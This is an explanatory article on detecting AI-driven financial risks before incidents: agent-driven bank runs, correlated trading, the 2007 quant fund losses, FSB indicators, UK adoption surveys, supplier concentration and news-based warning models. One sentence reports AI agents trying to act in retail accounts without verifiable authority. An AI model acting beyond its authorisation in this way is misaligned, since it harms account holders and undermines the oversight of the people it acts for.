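# Detecting AI-driven financial risks before incidents occur

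## Why AI-driven financial risks are hard to see in advance

AI-driven financial risks are the ways the use of artificial intelligence can cause losses at banks, funds and payment companies, or disrupt the markets they trade in. Central banks, regulators, academics and AI developers have begun to look for these risks before they cause harm. This work is new, and it is partly hypothetical because many of the harms officials describe have not happened yet.

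A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on which companies build many different products. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions, such as moving money or placing trades, towards a goal without a person approving each step. Agents sold under different names often run on the same foundation model and so share its flaws.

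Finance has used automation for decades, but usually for only one step in the process. A program executes a rule that a person wrote, or a statistical model predicts a price and a trader decides what to do. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) divides a financial agent into four layers, which handle incoming data, reasoning, the choice of strategy, and execution under controls. A single agent can therefore read a company's results, work out what they mean for a portfolio, and send the order. Gong expects most agents to work under human supervision in the near term.

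A financial incident is an event that causes harm, such as a bank run, a price collapse, a theft from an account or a payment system outage. The usefulness of early detection depends on lead time, the time between a warning and the harm. A bank can do very little with ten minutes' warning of mass withdrawals, but a supervisor with a year's warning can make the bank hold more cash.

### Triggers and vulnerabilities

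A vulnerability is a lasting weakness of the financial system that makes a shock do more damage. A trigger is the event that sets off losses where a vulnerability already exists. For example, a bank is vulnerable if it has lent its depositors' money out for thirty years while promising to repay them on demand. That mismatch can cause no harm for a decade. If a rumour then makes depositors rush to withdraw their money, the rumour is the trigger.

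Authorities look mainly for vulnerabilities, and the Federal Reserve's *Framework*, the US central bank's account of how it monitors financial stability, gives the reason. Triggers (it uses the word "shocks") are "typically surprises and are inherently difficult to predict", whereas vulnerabilities build up over time. The Federal Reserve concentrates on four of them:

- asset prices that are high relative to economic fundamentals
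- heavy borrowing by households and businesses
- heavy borrowing by financial firms, which leaves them little room to absorb losses
- funding that investors can pull out at short notice

A supervisor can count the deposits that are vulnerable to a bank run, even though nobody can forecast the rumour that would start one. Reducing a vulnerability also limits the damage from triggers that nobody has thought of. However, this approach gives almost no information about when an incident will happen.

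AI fits only partly into the Federal Reserve's four-category scheme. The Federal Reserve says some risks fall outside the scheme because they are novel or hard to quantify, and its page describing the scheme dates from June 2022, before ChatGPT. None of the categories measures how many depositors use the same AI agent, or how many funds would sell in response to the same headline. AI can still affect the existing categories, for instance by speeding up withdrawals of short-notice funding. *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System* (Cook, 2026), a speech by the Federal Reserve governor who chairs its financial stability committee, treats AI both as something that interacts with long-standing vulnerabilities and as a possible shock in its own right.

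### Customers, competitors and attackers

Suppose a saver tells an AI agent to keep her money wherever it is safe and earns the most. The agent notices a better rate elsewhere, or signs of strain at her bank, and moves the balance overnight. One such transfer would be harmless, but a hundred thousand could drain a bank before its managers had time to meet. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned of this risk in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) cites technical hurdles and depositors' inertia as reasons to doubt that such runs are close. But customers are quickly taking up agents for shopping and payments, according to participants in a US regulators' roundtable summarised by FSOC (2026). Banks' fraud and identity checks are also poorly suited to these agents,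 because banks designed them for people rather than for software acting as the customer, according to two industry leaders in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026).

A firm can also be exposed to risk through its competitors' AI systems. For example, forty funds might run their trading systems on two foundation models. If a company publishes an ambiguous sentence about its debts, most of those systems could classify it as bad news and sell the company's shares within the same second. A fund that uses no AI would still see its shares in that company lose value. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, written for the International Monetary Fund, Adrian (2026) expects that future flash crashes (price collapses within minutes) may come less from coding errors than from many AI systems reacting in parallel to the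 same information. This is also a forecast, since EconoTimes reported Barr as saying that traders did not yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading.

The forty funds show correlated behaviour, which means many agents or firms acting alike at the same time, whether or not they copy each other. Herding is a narrower term for following what others have done instead of acting on one's own information. A fund that likes a share but sells because everyone else is selling is herding. Herding can be easier to detect early because somebody has to move before others can follow, and an observer may catch the first movers. Systems that share a model and a news feed may show no sign of their similarity until a headline makes them all act at once.

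Attackers do not need to participate in the market to cause harm. For example, a payments clerk might receive a message in her manager's usual style, with the right project name and a plausible reason for haste, and send money to a thief. Adrian lists more convincing phishing of this kind, fraud that adapts to its target, and faster exploitation of newly discovered software flaws. Cook cites Anthropic's Mythos Preview, an AI model that has found previously undetectable flaws in widely used software. She adds that defenders can use the same tools and that the eventual effect on security is unclear.

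A bank can test every model it owns, require a person to approve each large payment and keep AI away from its trading desk, and still face these risks, because its controls cover only its own systems. Depositors can withdraw their money because the bank has promised to repay it, other people's trades set the prices of its assets, and intruders can get in through a supplier. Gong argues, on theoretical grounds, that the danger to the system depends less on how intelligent individual models are than on how institutions distribute, connect and govern them. Good controls at one firm can even harm others. A rule that cuts a fund's positions after a loss protects that fund, but the selling lowers prices for everyone who holds the same shares.

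### The quantitative funds in August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, well before modern AI, several of the most successful quantitative hedge funds, which choose shares by statistical model, suffered losses unprecedented in their histories. Press reports soon put their losses for the month so far at between 5 and 30 percent. The losses did not show in the wider market, where US share prices rose on both 7 and 8 August while the funds were losing heavily.

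Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, reconstructed the week from outside. Funds do not disclose their positions, so the two MIT researchers built a simple strategy to stand in for them. Like the real funds it was market-neutral: it bought some shares and sold short an equal value of others (borrowing them and selling them, to buy them back later), so that a general rise or fall in the market would roughly cancel out. Each day it bought the previous day's losers and shorted the winners, on the expectation that prices would swing back. The weight of share *i* on day *t* was

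ω(i,t) = −(1/N) × [R(i,t−1) − R(m,t−1)]

where N is the number of shares, R(i,t−1) is the share's return on the day before and R(m,t−1) is the average return of all N shares on that day. A share that lagged the average gets a positive weight, which means a purchase.

| Date in August 2007 | Test strategy | Same strategy at 8:1 leverage | S&P 500 share index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
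| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

At 8:1 leverage, purchases and short sales together totaled eight times the investors' capital. The strategy needed roughly that much leverage in 2006 to match its 1998 return at 2:1. By Thursday's close, the leveraged version had lost a little over a quarter of its capital. An investor who stayed in the strategy through Friday's close lost only 1.72 percent for the week, based on the sum of daily returns. Many managers had cut their positions by then and missed much of the rebound.

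Khandani and Lo propose that a large fund or a bank's trading desk, perhaps short of cash after losses on mortgage-related credit, sold a market-neutral share portfolio in a hurry. Its sales pushed down the prices of the shares it had owned, and buying back its short positions pushed up the prices of the shares it had bet against. Every fund with a similar portfolio lost money on both its long and short positions. Those funds then reduced their own positions, as a precaution or because they had hit their lenders' limits, which moved the same prices further. Friday's rebound fits this account, since prices distorted by a forced sale tend to recover once the sale is over.

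The portfolios became similar without managers copying each other, because managers had searched the same historical data for the same patterns and many used the same commercial risk software. Each portfolio was diversified across hundreds of shares and looked sound on its own. Competition had also reduced returns. Before trading costs, the test strategy's average daily return fell from 1.38 percent in 1995 to 0.13 percent in 2007, and funds borrowed more to make up the difference. Russia's default in August 1998 shook hedge funds but barely affected the same strategy. So the vulnerability grew over the next nine years, and the trigger probably came from a market outside these funds' business.

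*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2008), a follow-up a year later, used records of individual trades. It found signs that funds had begun unwinding such portfolios in July, with a burst of selling on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on 6 August, before the general collapse on the 8th. These signs came a week, perhaps a month, before the collapse, but the July drift was unremarkable by itself and looked significant only after the later losses. The follow-up quotes Goldman Sachs's asset management arm, which doubted that there had been "any obvious early warning signs". Khandani and Lo also withdrew their earlier assumption that some insiders knew what had happened, and thought that even direct participants may not have seen the wider picture. Both papers call their conclusions tentative, and neither identifies the first seller.

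### Obstacles to early detection

The funds of 2007 had risk models, but the models were based on historical data that contained no such week. Khandani and Lo note that estimates based only on historical data cannot reflect the possibility of an extreme event missing from that data. Goldman Sachs's finance chief spoke at the time of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", a description that reflects flaws in the models more than the true odds of such moves. Quiet years can also mislead, because these strategies tended to dampen price swings, and funds then used the low measured risk to justify more borrowing. The record for AI agents is even shorter and consists mostly of near misses, which are failures that someone stopped or that happened to do no harm. For example, Barr said major banks had found agents trying to act in retail accounts without verifiable authority, as EconoTimes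 reported.

AI systems also change after their owners have tested them. Cook notes that older trading algorithms follow hard-coded rules, while newer ones learn from experience and adapt to current market conditions. A supplier may update the underlying foundation model, or the owner may rewrite the instructions or connect a new tool, so a test result applies only to the version tested. Even a system that never changes can become riskier as others adopt it, and testing that system alone would not reveal this. For example, one fund can safely abandon a strategy that would be unsafe for a hundred funds to abandon together.

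AI-driven risks are also hard to see because the data is split among firms. A bank sees its own accounts, a fund its own positions, and an AI developer the traffic to its own models. The overlap between them, which caused the damage in 2007, appears in nobody's records. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, told the G20 in October 2025 that a lack of data and transparency made dependence on outside suppliers, market correlations and cyber risks among the hardest vulnerabilities to monitor, according to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). Firms have good reasons for secrecy, since a fund that reveals its strategy gives away what its investors pay for. Khandani and Lo thought it might be impossible to map the links between hedge funds without more regulatory oversight. They also doubted that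 funds would keep limiting their borrowing voluntarily, because each manager gains by borrowing more while the others cut back.

### Methods of looking ahead

Some early detection methods rely on records of past crises or on data that firms report. Others use laboratory experiments or computer simulations to produce evidence about events that have not occurred.

| Method | What it observes |
| --- | --- |
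| Indicators | How many firms use AI, for what purposes and from which suppliers |
| Warning models | Patterns in market prices and news that came before earlier periods of stress |
| Laboratory experiments | The choices AI systems make in a controlled task, such as whether to withdraw a deposit |
| Simulated markets | The prices and trades that emerge when many artificial traders interact |
| Model testing | What a new AI model could do for an attacker |
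| Live monitoring | The actions, messages and written reasoning of agents already in use |
| Stress exercises | How firms and authorities would cope with an imagined crisis |

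## Indicators of AI use across the financial system

Supervisors can look for AI-related vulnerabilities by tracking how many firms use AI, what they allow it to do and who supplies it. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national authorities and international standard-setters, has made the broadest attempt to define what to track. Its proposals are not binding and take effect only where national authorities adopt them.

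In a 2024 report, the FSB named four main vulnerabilities that AI could make worse: dependence on a few outside suppliers, correlated markets, cyber risk, and weak control over models and their data. It also warned of AI-generated fraud and disinformation. South Africa, which held the G20 presidency in 2025, asked how authorities could monitor these vulnerabilities, and the FSB responded with *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025).

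The FSB surveyed its member authorities in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. It also interviewed experienced officials, read published surveys, and met financial firms, academics and AI suppliers. Its evidence is therefore more about what supervisors can observe of AI use than about how AI affects markets. Most of the authorities collected data on AI adoption, usually through questionnaires, slightly more than half of which were voluntary. Fewer than half of the authorities collected data every year, and none more often. Only a few collected data on AI-related market correlations, the kind of overlap that hurt the quantitative funds in August 2007.

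### Direct and proxy indicators

A direct indicator, such as the number of AI systems in a bank's inventory, measures the quantity of interest itself. A proxy indicator measures something related when nobody can measure that quantity directly. The FSB's proxies for AI adoption include patent applications, job advertisements, technology spending and mentions of AI in calls with investors. These are easy to collect because they require no extra reporting from firms.

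Patents alone can give the false impression that AI adoption has stalled. AI's share of patent applications by the largest US banks grew for most of a decade and then levelled off for three years, according to the FSB. But a fortnightly US Census Bureau survey showed lenders' use of AI rising sharply in 2025. A likely explanation is that banks were buying AI that other companies had invented.

| Vulnerability | Main indicators on the FSB's list |
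| --- | --- |
| Supplier dependence | Share of AI applications that come from outside suppliers; number of critical AI services that rest on one supplier or on closely connected ones; number of systemically important firms that need outside AI for critical operations; cost and performance of rival services |
| Correlated markets | Number of firms using each common pre-trained model or data source; statistical links between AI adoption and price swings; autonomy of AI systems in key markets |
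| Cyber risk | AI-related attacks on financial firms; internal incidents, such as staff leaking data to an AI tool; incidents at outside suppliers; uses of AI in defence |
| Model governance | AI's share of the models in firms' inventories; supervisors' findings of weak AI controls; degree of automated decision-making |

Most of the indicators for supplier dependence, cyber risk and governance are direct counts. The cost and performance of rival services are closer to a proxy for how easily a firm could switch. The FSB offers only proxies for correlated markets, because direct measures, such as measures of how AI models interact, do not exist yet. It also found little empirical evidence so far that AI-driven correlations affect market outcomes.

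A supervisor needs a list of critical AI services from every firm to count how many depend on the same supplier. A service is critical if its failure could seriously damage the firm's viability, main operations or ability to meet legal obligations. The list has to name each service's direct supplier and the companies that supplier relies on. The supervisor could then work out which single failure would affect the most firms. This warning could come months or years before an incident, since firms seldom replace a critical supplier quickly.

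The number of firms using each pre-trained model is probably the most useful indicator of the risk of correlated markets. To count them, a supervisor needs to know each model's name and version, the task it is used for and the data feeds it receives. The supervisor could then discover, for example, that forty funds run on two models before any news makes them sell together. The count would not establish that they will sell together, because the funds may give the same model different instructions, data and limits.

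Researchers can sometimes detect shared use without asking firms. The FSB cites a 2024 working paper by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao, who compared trading during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times. They found robust associations between outages and trading volume, the variability of returns, and the gap between buying and selling prices. If trading changes when ChatGPT fails, some traders presumably rely on it. Researchers cannot identify those traders with this method, and an outage may be more likely on a busy news day, when trading is unusual anyway.

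Counting incidents at AI suppliers requires many firms to report in a common format, with a field for whether AI played a part. The FSB has designed a common format, called FIRE, for operational and cyber incidents in general. The count could expose a weak point that many banks share. But each report describes an incident that has already happened, so it gives early warning only if the incident was a near miss or if there are firms the problem has not yet reached. Victims may also not know that an attacker used AI.

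To assess the degree of automated decision-making, a supervisor needs a description of each system that covers which actions it takes alone, which need a person's approval, and what limits apply. The supervisor could then judge how much time people would have to stop a mistake. In the UK's 2024 survey, 55 percent of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, and 24 percent of those were semi-autonomous, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. A rising figure would be a warning even if no system had yet gone wrong.

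### Adoption from 2022 to 2026

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed AI use in UK financial firms in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026. The third survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), found that 75 percent of firms used AI and that outside suppliers had implemented a third of the uses. The three most-named suppliers of each type accounted for 73 percent of the cloud providers that firms listed, 44 percent of the model providers and 33 percent of the data providers. The figure for model providers was 18 percent in 2022, according to the Financial Stability Board. Nearly half of the firms using AI said they only partly understood it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*.

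The newest results come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86 percent of firms were using AI, up from 58 percent in 2022. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey, and 80 percent of those had deployed AI agents. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, made up 56 percent of reported AI systems.

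Outside suppliers had implemented 39 percent of the systems, up from 33 percent in 2024 and 17 percent in 2022. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports a steeper rise among the systems that firms consider most important, from 35 percent in 2024 to 53 percent. Only 24 percent of firms claimed deep knowledge of their suppliers' systems, compared with 77 percent for systems they had built themselves, and 81 percent relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

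The number of high-importance systems rose even though their share of the total fell from 16 to about 7 percent, so the smaller share does not indicate a retreat from risky uses. The total number of reported systems must have more than doubled, partly because more firms responded than the 118 in 2024. Use is also very uneven. Wraight notes that ten firms accounted for 43 percent of all reported systems, while almost half of the firms reported ten or fewer. A survey that gives every firm equal weight is therefore a poor guide to where most of the AI is.

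AI adoption elsewhere also depends on a few companies. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research centre, surveyed firms around the world for its *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) and found that 76 percent used OpenAI, 57 percent Google and 35 percent Anthropic. According to the FSB, the Swiss supervisor found in 2024 that many smaller institutions relied entirely on outside suppliers for their AI.

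### Autonomy in trading

DIGIT reports that only 2 percent of the UK firms that completed the 2026 survey, or about two firms, had AI agents that could start and complete actions with little human involvement. Of these firms, 80 percent used agents to support people's decisions, 46 percent had agents that carried out actions within preset rules, and 22 percent used agents that needed human approval for certain actions. No more than 9 percent expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or initiating payments.

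Large trading firms elsewhere appear similarly cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

These figures suggest that fully autonomous AI traders are unlikely to cause a market crash in the near term, at least in the UK. However, the figures are based on the number of firms, not how much each one trades, so they would barely change if a single large fund let an agent make its decisions. They could also miss correlated behaviour when people make the final decisions. For example, traders at fifty firms might ask the same model what a headline means and all sell in response.

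### Concentration and the suppliers behind suppliers

Concentration is the degree to which many firms depend on the same few suppliers or models. Economists often measure it with the Herfindahl index, the sum of squared market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where s₁ is the first supplier's share of the market, s₂ the second's, and so on for n suppliers. The index is 1 if everyone uses one supplier, and 1/n if n suppliers have equal shares. If each firm has one supplier and all firms are the same size, H is also the chance that two firms drawn at random share a supplier (counting the chance of drawing the same firm twice).

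Imagine ten equal banks. Seven buy an AI service from supplier A, two from B and one from C, so

H = 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54

Now suppose the supervisor learns that B built its product on A's model. Nine banks depend on that model, and

H = 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82

No bank has changed its supplier or its contract, but a flaw in A's model could now affect nine banks, including two that may have chosen B to avoid relying on A. Combining two suppliers with shares a and b raises the index by 2ab, which here is 2 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.28. A supervisor who counts suppliers by name will therefore underestimate concentration whenever one supplier secretly or indirectly depends on another.

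If A, B and C all rent computers from the same cloud company, one failure at that company could stop services at all ten banks.

| What the supervisor counts | Shares | Herfindahl index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier on the contract | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.54 |
| Underlying model | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Cloud company | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Which figure to use depends on the type of failure. Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's output, so that others can run copies on their own machines. If B runs its own copy of A's model, an outage at A would not affect B's customers, so 0.54 is the better guide to outage risk. The copy would still share the original's errors and tendencies, so 0.82 is the better guide to correlated behaviour.

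The FSB divides the generative AI supply chain into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and applications. It considers specialised chips the most concentrated layer, and notes that large technology companies increasingly operate in several layers. The Bank of England convenes an AI Consortium to discuss such risks. Its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June describe a survey within a workshop's professional network that suggested concentration arises mainly in models and computing, where firms have few alternatives.

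Published figures are too coarse to compute the index for any of these layers. DIGIT reports that the three largest providers accounted for 79 percent of the cloud and computing relationships in the UK's 2026 survey. H would be about 0.21 if those three were equal in size and the rest of the market consisted of tiny companies, but about 0.62 if one of them had nearly all of the 79 percent. The CCAF percentages cannot go into the formula either, because many firms use several developers and the percentages add up to 168. Those firms also differ in how they depend on their suppliers, since some have a tested backup and others need all their suppliers at once.

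Even an exact concentration index would not measure how much a service matters or how quickly a firm could replace it. An outage could seriously harm three banks that use a model to approve payments, but may only inconvenience nine that use it to summarise meetings. The FSB therefore considers concentration alongside criticality and substitutability, the ease of switching to another supplier.

The UK can already supervise some suppliers directly. Wraight reports that the Treasury has designated four cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle) as "critical third parties", and that regulators were due to begin overseeing them in July 2026. The list includes no specialist developers of AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

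### Gaps in the data

Authorities told the FSB that they lack agreed definitions of AI and common ways to report it. Some firms that buy a model and modify it report the result as a supplier's system, while others report it as their own. In the ten-bank example, if two of A's seven customers reported their modified versions as in-house systems, a count by name would give shares of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The index would fall from 0.54 to 0.32, although the banks' dependence on A's model had not changed.

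Surveys can also produce very different estimates of AI adoption. According to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, a government survey from early 2025 put adoption at 21 percent of firms in finance and real estate, while the Bank and the FCA had found about 75 percent. The two surveys covered different populations, and across the economy larger firms were more than twice as likely as smaller ones to have adopted AI. Both figures could be right, but someone who compared the 21 percent with another country's 75 percent could mistake a difference in sampling for a difference in risk.

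According to DIGIT, the UK regulators cautioned that changes in respondents and scope limit comparison between their 2024 and 2026 survey results. Firms that volunteer for a survey may also differ from those that do not. The surveys mostly rely on each firm's own view of which systems are critical, so they can miss shared risks. For example, a coding tool that each bank considers minor could matter if every bank used it.

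The figures also arrive late. The Bank and the FCA published their 2022 survey that October, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and the next one in November 2024, so their series had no new data for the first two years of the generative AI boom. Firms had until 31 July to respond to the 2026 survey (Berchem, 2026, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*), and the results came out almost three months later. This is quick enough to track a gradual increase in dependence on suppliers, but it would be of little use if many firms adopted the same trading agent within one summer.

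### Registers of AI use

The FSB's indicators include registers of critical AI services, which are standing lists of the services firms use, with each service's supplier and purpose. The FSB does not recommend that authorities make these registers compulsory, but some authorities plan standardised reporting requirements.

The main argument for requiring firms to report their AI use is that voluntary surveys fall short. A mandatory register would cover firms that prefer not to answer, apply the same definition to every firm, and let the supervisor combine their entries, which no individual bank can do.

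However, data collection is expensive for firms and supervisors, and the FSB warns that snapshots of such a fast-moving technology could soon be out of date. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), an industry body, raises a related concern in its *Response to Consultation* on the FSB's later guidance for firms, asking for an approach that is based on principles, proportionate to the risk and neutral between technologies. Some evidence also suggests that compulsion is unnecessary. One authority told the FSB that it had achieved a very high response rate to a voluntary survey by keeping the questions simple.

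Limiting the register to high-importance systems would address much of the objection about cost. These systems were only about 7 percent of those reported in the UK in 2026, so the register would leave out more than nine-tenths of the entries. Firms could keep it more current by updating it when they changed a supplier or model, instead of once a year. However, it would miss minor tools that many firms share.

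A bank cannot easily report what it does not know. Members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium said that firms have limited knowledge of how suppliers design their models and when they update them, and that updates sometimes come at short notice, according to the February *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). In the ten-bank example, B's two customers could fill in every field honestly and still leave out A. A register would show B's link to A only if B had to disclose it, which would require terms in the banks' contracts or legal powers over suppliers.

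### The June 2026 consultation

After addressing what authorities should measure, the FSB proposed a menu of 12 "sound practices" for financial firms adopting AI in June 2026 (FSB, 2026). The proposal was aimed mainly at boards and senior managers, included case studies from firms, and was open for comment until 22 July. The practices cover the governance of AI across the firm, its management from development to retirement, and AI-related cyber risk, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). They include assessing how important each system is, checking its performance and keeping it under human oversight.

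The proposal would contribute to early detection indirectly, as it does not create a register or new indicators for the whole financial system. A supervisor cannot add up critical AI services across a hundred banks until each bank has assessed its own, and it cannot track behavioural drift (a gradual change in how an AI system acts after testing) unless the bank monitors the system. According to DIGIT, 94 percent of the firms that answered the UK's 2026 survey in full had company-wide AI policies or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring.

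Like the internal controls of any single bank, the 12 practices do not prevent a firm from using the same model as its competitors. Scottish Financial News' *FSB consults on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI* (2026) reported that the FSB planned to publish the final version later in 2026 for the G20, under the US presidency.

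## Warning models that read market prices and news

Some economists use market prices and news to predict when harm might occur, which counts of AI systems and suppliers cannot show. Their models use AI to predict financial stress of any kind, so whether they would detect stress caused by AI is a separate question.

Earlier warning models have a mixed record. Traditional systems often raise many false alarms or miss new sources of risk, according to a review of newer models published by the Systemic Risk Centre (2026). Machine learning has not clearly solved these problems. Slides by the economist Gaston Gelos cite a 2019 study in which it predicted banking crises poorly and two 2020 studies in which it had better results with a broader definition of financial crises. *Systemic Risk Radar* (2025), a crash-warning model based on links between shares and sectors, detected signals before three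 past crashes but performed inconsistently across types of crisis.

### A forecast of currency market stress

*Harnessing artificial intelligence for monitoring financial markets* (Aquilina, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) is a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. It presents a model with two stages. First, a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) forecasts market stress about three months ahead and shows which inputs it is weighting most. If it forecasts high stress, a language model then searches recent news for developments related to those inputs.

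The network predicts a small price discrepancy. A trader can exchange euros for yen directly, or buy dollars first and then exchange those for yen. The gap between the two routes is

gap = S(EUR/JPY) − S(EUR/USD) × S(USD/JPY)

where each S is the price of the first currency in units of the second. If a euro costs 1.10 dollars and a dollar costs 150 yen, the indirect price of a euro is 165 yen. A direct price of 165.02 would leave a gap of 0.02 yen. Traders can profit from such a gap, so it normally closes within seconds. Larger or more persistent gaps suggest that the firms that usually close them lack the money or the willingness to trade.

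The researchers measured the gap every minute and calculated its standard deviation (how widely it varied) for each day, because gaps in opposite directions would cancel out in a simple average. They then averaged the daily standard deviations over 20 trading days to reduce noise.

The network's inputs are 125 daily market series, including bond yields, share returns, expected volatility, exchange rates and the cost of trading currencies. It is a recurrent neural network, so it processes the days in order and carries a memory from one to the next. The same price move can therefore produce different forecasts in calm and tense months. Learned controls called gates determine how much of the old memory the network keeps and how much new information it adds. Each forecast covers a 20-day window that starts 60 business days later, so a forecast made in early July covers most of October.

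### Results from 2021 to 2024

The researchers trained the network on data up to the end of 2020 and tested it on the next three and a half years. This is an out-of-sample test, meaning the network was not trained on the test data.

| Episode | What the model forecast about three months ahead |
| --- | --- |
| Start of the Covid-19 pandemic, 2020 | Essentially nothing |
| UK pension fund crisis, September 2022 | Some signs of higher stress |
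| Banking turmoil, March 2023 | A clearer rise in stress |
| US government bond sell-off, October 2023 | Higher stress, forecast in July |

Aquilina and colleagues say the network failed to anticipate the Covid-19 episode because the pandemic began outside the financial system. But it failed even though its training data covered early 2020, when the episode occurred.

The forecasts were also slightly less accurate than those of a much simpler model, both across the whole test period and on ten dates of known market stress. The simpler model predicts the gap from the gap's past values and in practice mostly carries today's value forward. The network did better at following the direction of change. Its forecasts accounted for 53 percent of the variation in the actual gap, and they remained informative when the researchers added the simple model's forecasts to the comparison.

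That is weaker evidence of early warning than it seems. In the test period, the forecasts correlated about equally (0.8) with the gap on the target date and the gap 70 days earlier. A forecast that mostly described current conditions could produce the same pattern if those conditions persisted.

Aquilina, Araujo and colleagues argue in a policy brief that the network's smooth forecasts reduce false alarms. Neither the brief nor the paper gives a false-alarm rate or says how high a forecast must be to count as an alarm. A smooth forecast can also miss real stress. The forecast stayed fairly stable until mid-2022, a period that included four of the ten stress dates, among them the collapse of the investment firm Archegos in March 2021. Those events may not have disturbed the euro-yen market much. If so, the network forecast the gap correctly, but the gap was a poor guide to stress elsewhere.

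### What the input weights explain

Neural networks are hard to interpret because they combine many inputs in ways that nobody specified. The BIS model makes its warnings more readable by giving every input a visible weight each day. A part of the network first assigns each input a score, o, and then converts the scores into weights:

w(i) = e^(o(i)/τ) / [e^(o(1)/τ) + … + e^(o(125)/τ)]

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The number τ, which the network also learns, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. If there were only three inputs, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at τ = 1, and about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at τ = 0.5. The network scales the weights so that the top input keeps its full value, then multiplies each input by its scaled weight before making the forecast.

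Before the takeover of Credit Suisse in March 2023, the weights rose on inputs measuring trading conditions for the euro and price gaps between the dollar, euro and Swiss franc. This could have led a supervisor to look at European and Swiss currency markets, but it would not have shown that a Swiss bank was in trouble, because none of the inputs measured banks directly.

The weights are also an imperfect guide to the forecast. They sometimes changed considerably while the forecast barely moved, and some changes matched no known stress event. Because the weights must add up to 1, an input can lose weight just because another gains it. All 125 inputs also help determine the weights, so an input with almost no weight can still affect the forecast by changing the weights on other inputs.

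One way to check such explanations is to remove the inputs with the highest weights and see whether the forecast gets worse. *CVTA* (2026) describes a forecasting model whose weights passed such a test. *NVExplain* (2026) reports a related test of attention weights, which indicate how much a model draws on each past time step. On exchange-rate data, the attention weights passed 13.3 percent of the time, compared with 17.3 percent for time steps chosen at random. On weather data they did far better than chance. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* that built-in explanations in general are not guaranteed to show what drove a forecast. Aquilina and colleagues report no removal test for the BIS model, so its weights are better treated as suggestions about where to look than as evidence of causes.

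For the October 2023 sell-off, the researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro about 1,000 news articles from the first half of July and told it which market series had unusual signals. They asked it for the three developments a supervisor should watch. The first it listed was disagreement over Federal Reserve policy, which the researchers link to the later sell-off.

They chose this language model because they believed its training data ended in early 2023. However, the documented knowledge cutoff for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is January 2025, so its training data may cover the sell-off. The researchers also don't report searching the same articles without the weights, a comparison that would have shown whether the weights helped.

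### SPOT, a measure of triggers in the news

Kellner, Lang and colleagues, in *A SPOT in the dark*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper from July 2026, try to measure possible triggers as well as vulnerabilities. SPOT stands for Severity and Probability Of Triggers. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, to classify about 1.07 million *Financial Times* articles published between January 2005 and May 2026. The process has three steps:

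1. The model keeps articles that are mainly about the economy or finance, which left about 654,000.
2. It keeps those describing an event that could severely harm the euro area's economy or financial system within a year, which left about 146,000.
3. It scores the event's probability and severity from 0 to 3, and records its likely timing and source.

The indicator for each month is

SPOT = (1/N) × [p(1)s(1) + p(2)s(2) + … + p(N)s(N)]

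where N is the number of economic and financial articles, and p and s are each article's probability and severity scores. Articles that describe no trigger score zero. Suppose that a month has 100 such articles, of which 20 score 2 for both probability and severity and five score 3 for both. SPOT would be (20 × 4 + 5 × 9)/100 = 1.25. Its average from 2005 to 2025 was 1.06. The published series is a three-month moving average.

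SPOT peaked around the start of the 2008 financial crisis, the euro area debt crisis, the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Kellner and colleagues conclude that it rises before major events. But when they compared it with the ECB's index of current market stress, the two moved together most closely in the same quarter, with neither leading. Weekly versions of SPOT rose earlier at the start of some crises but were noisier.

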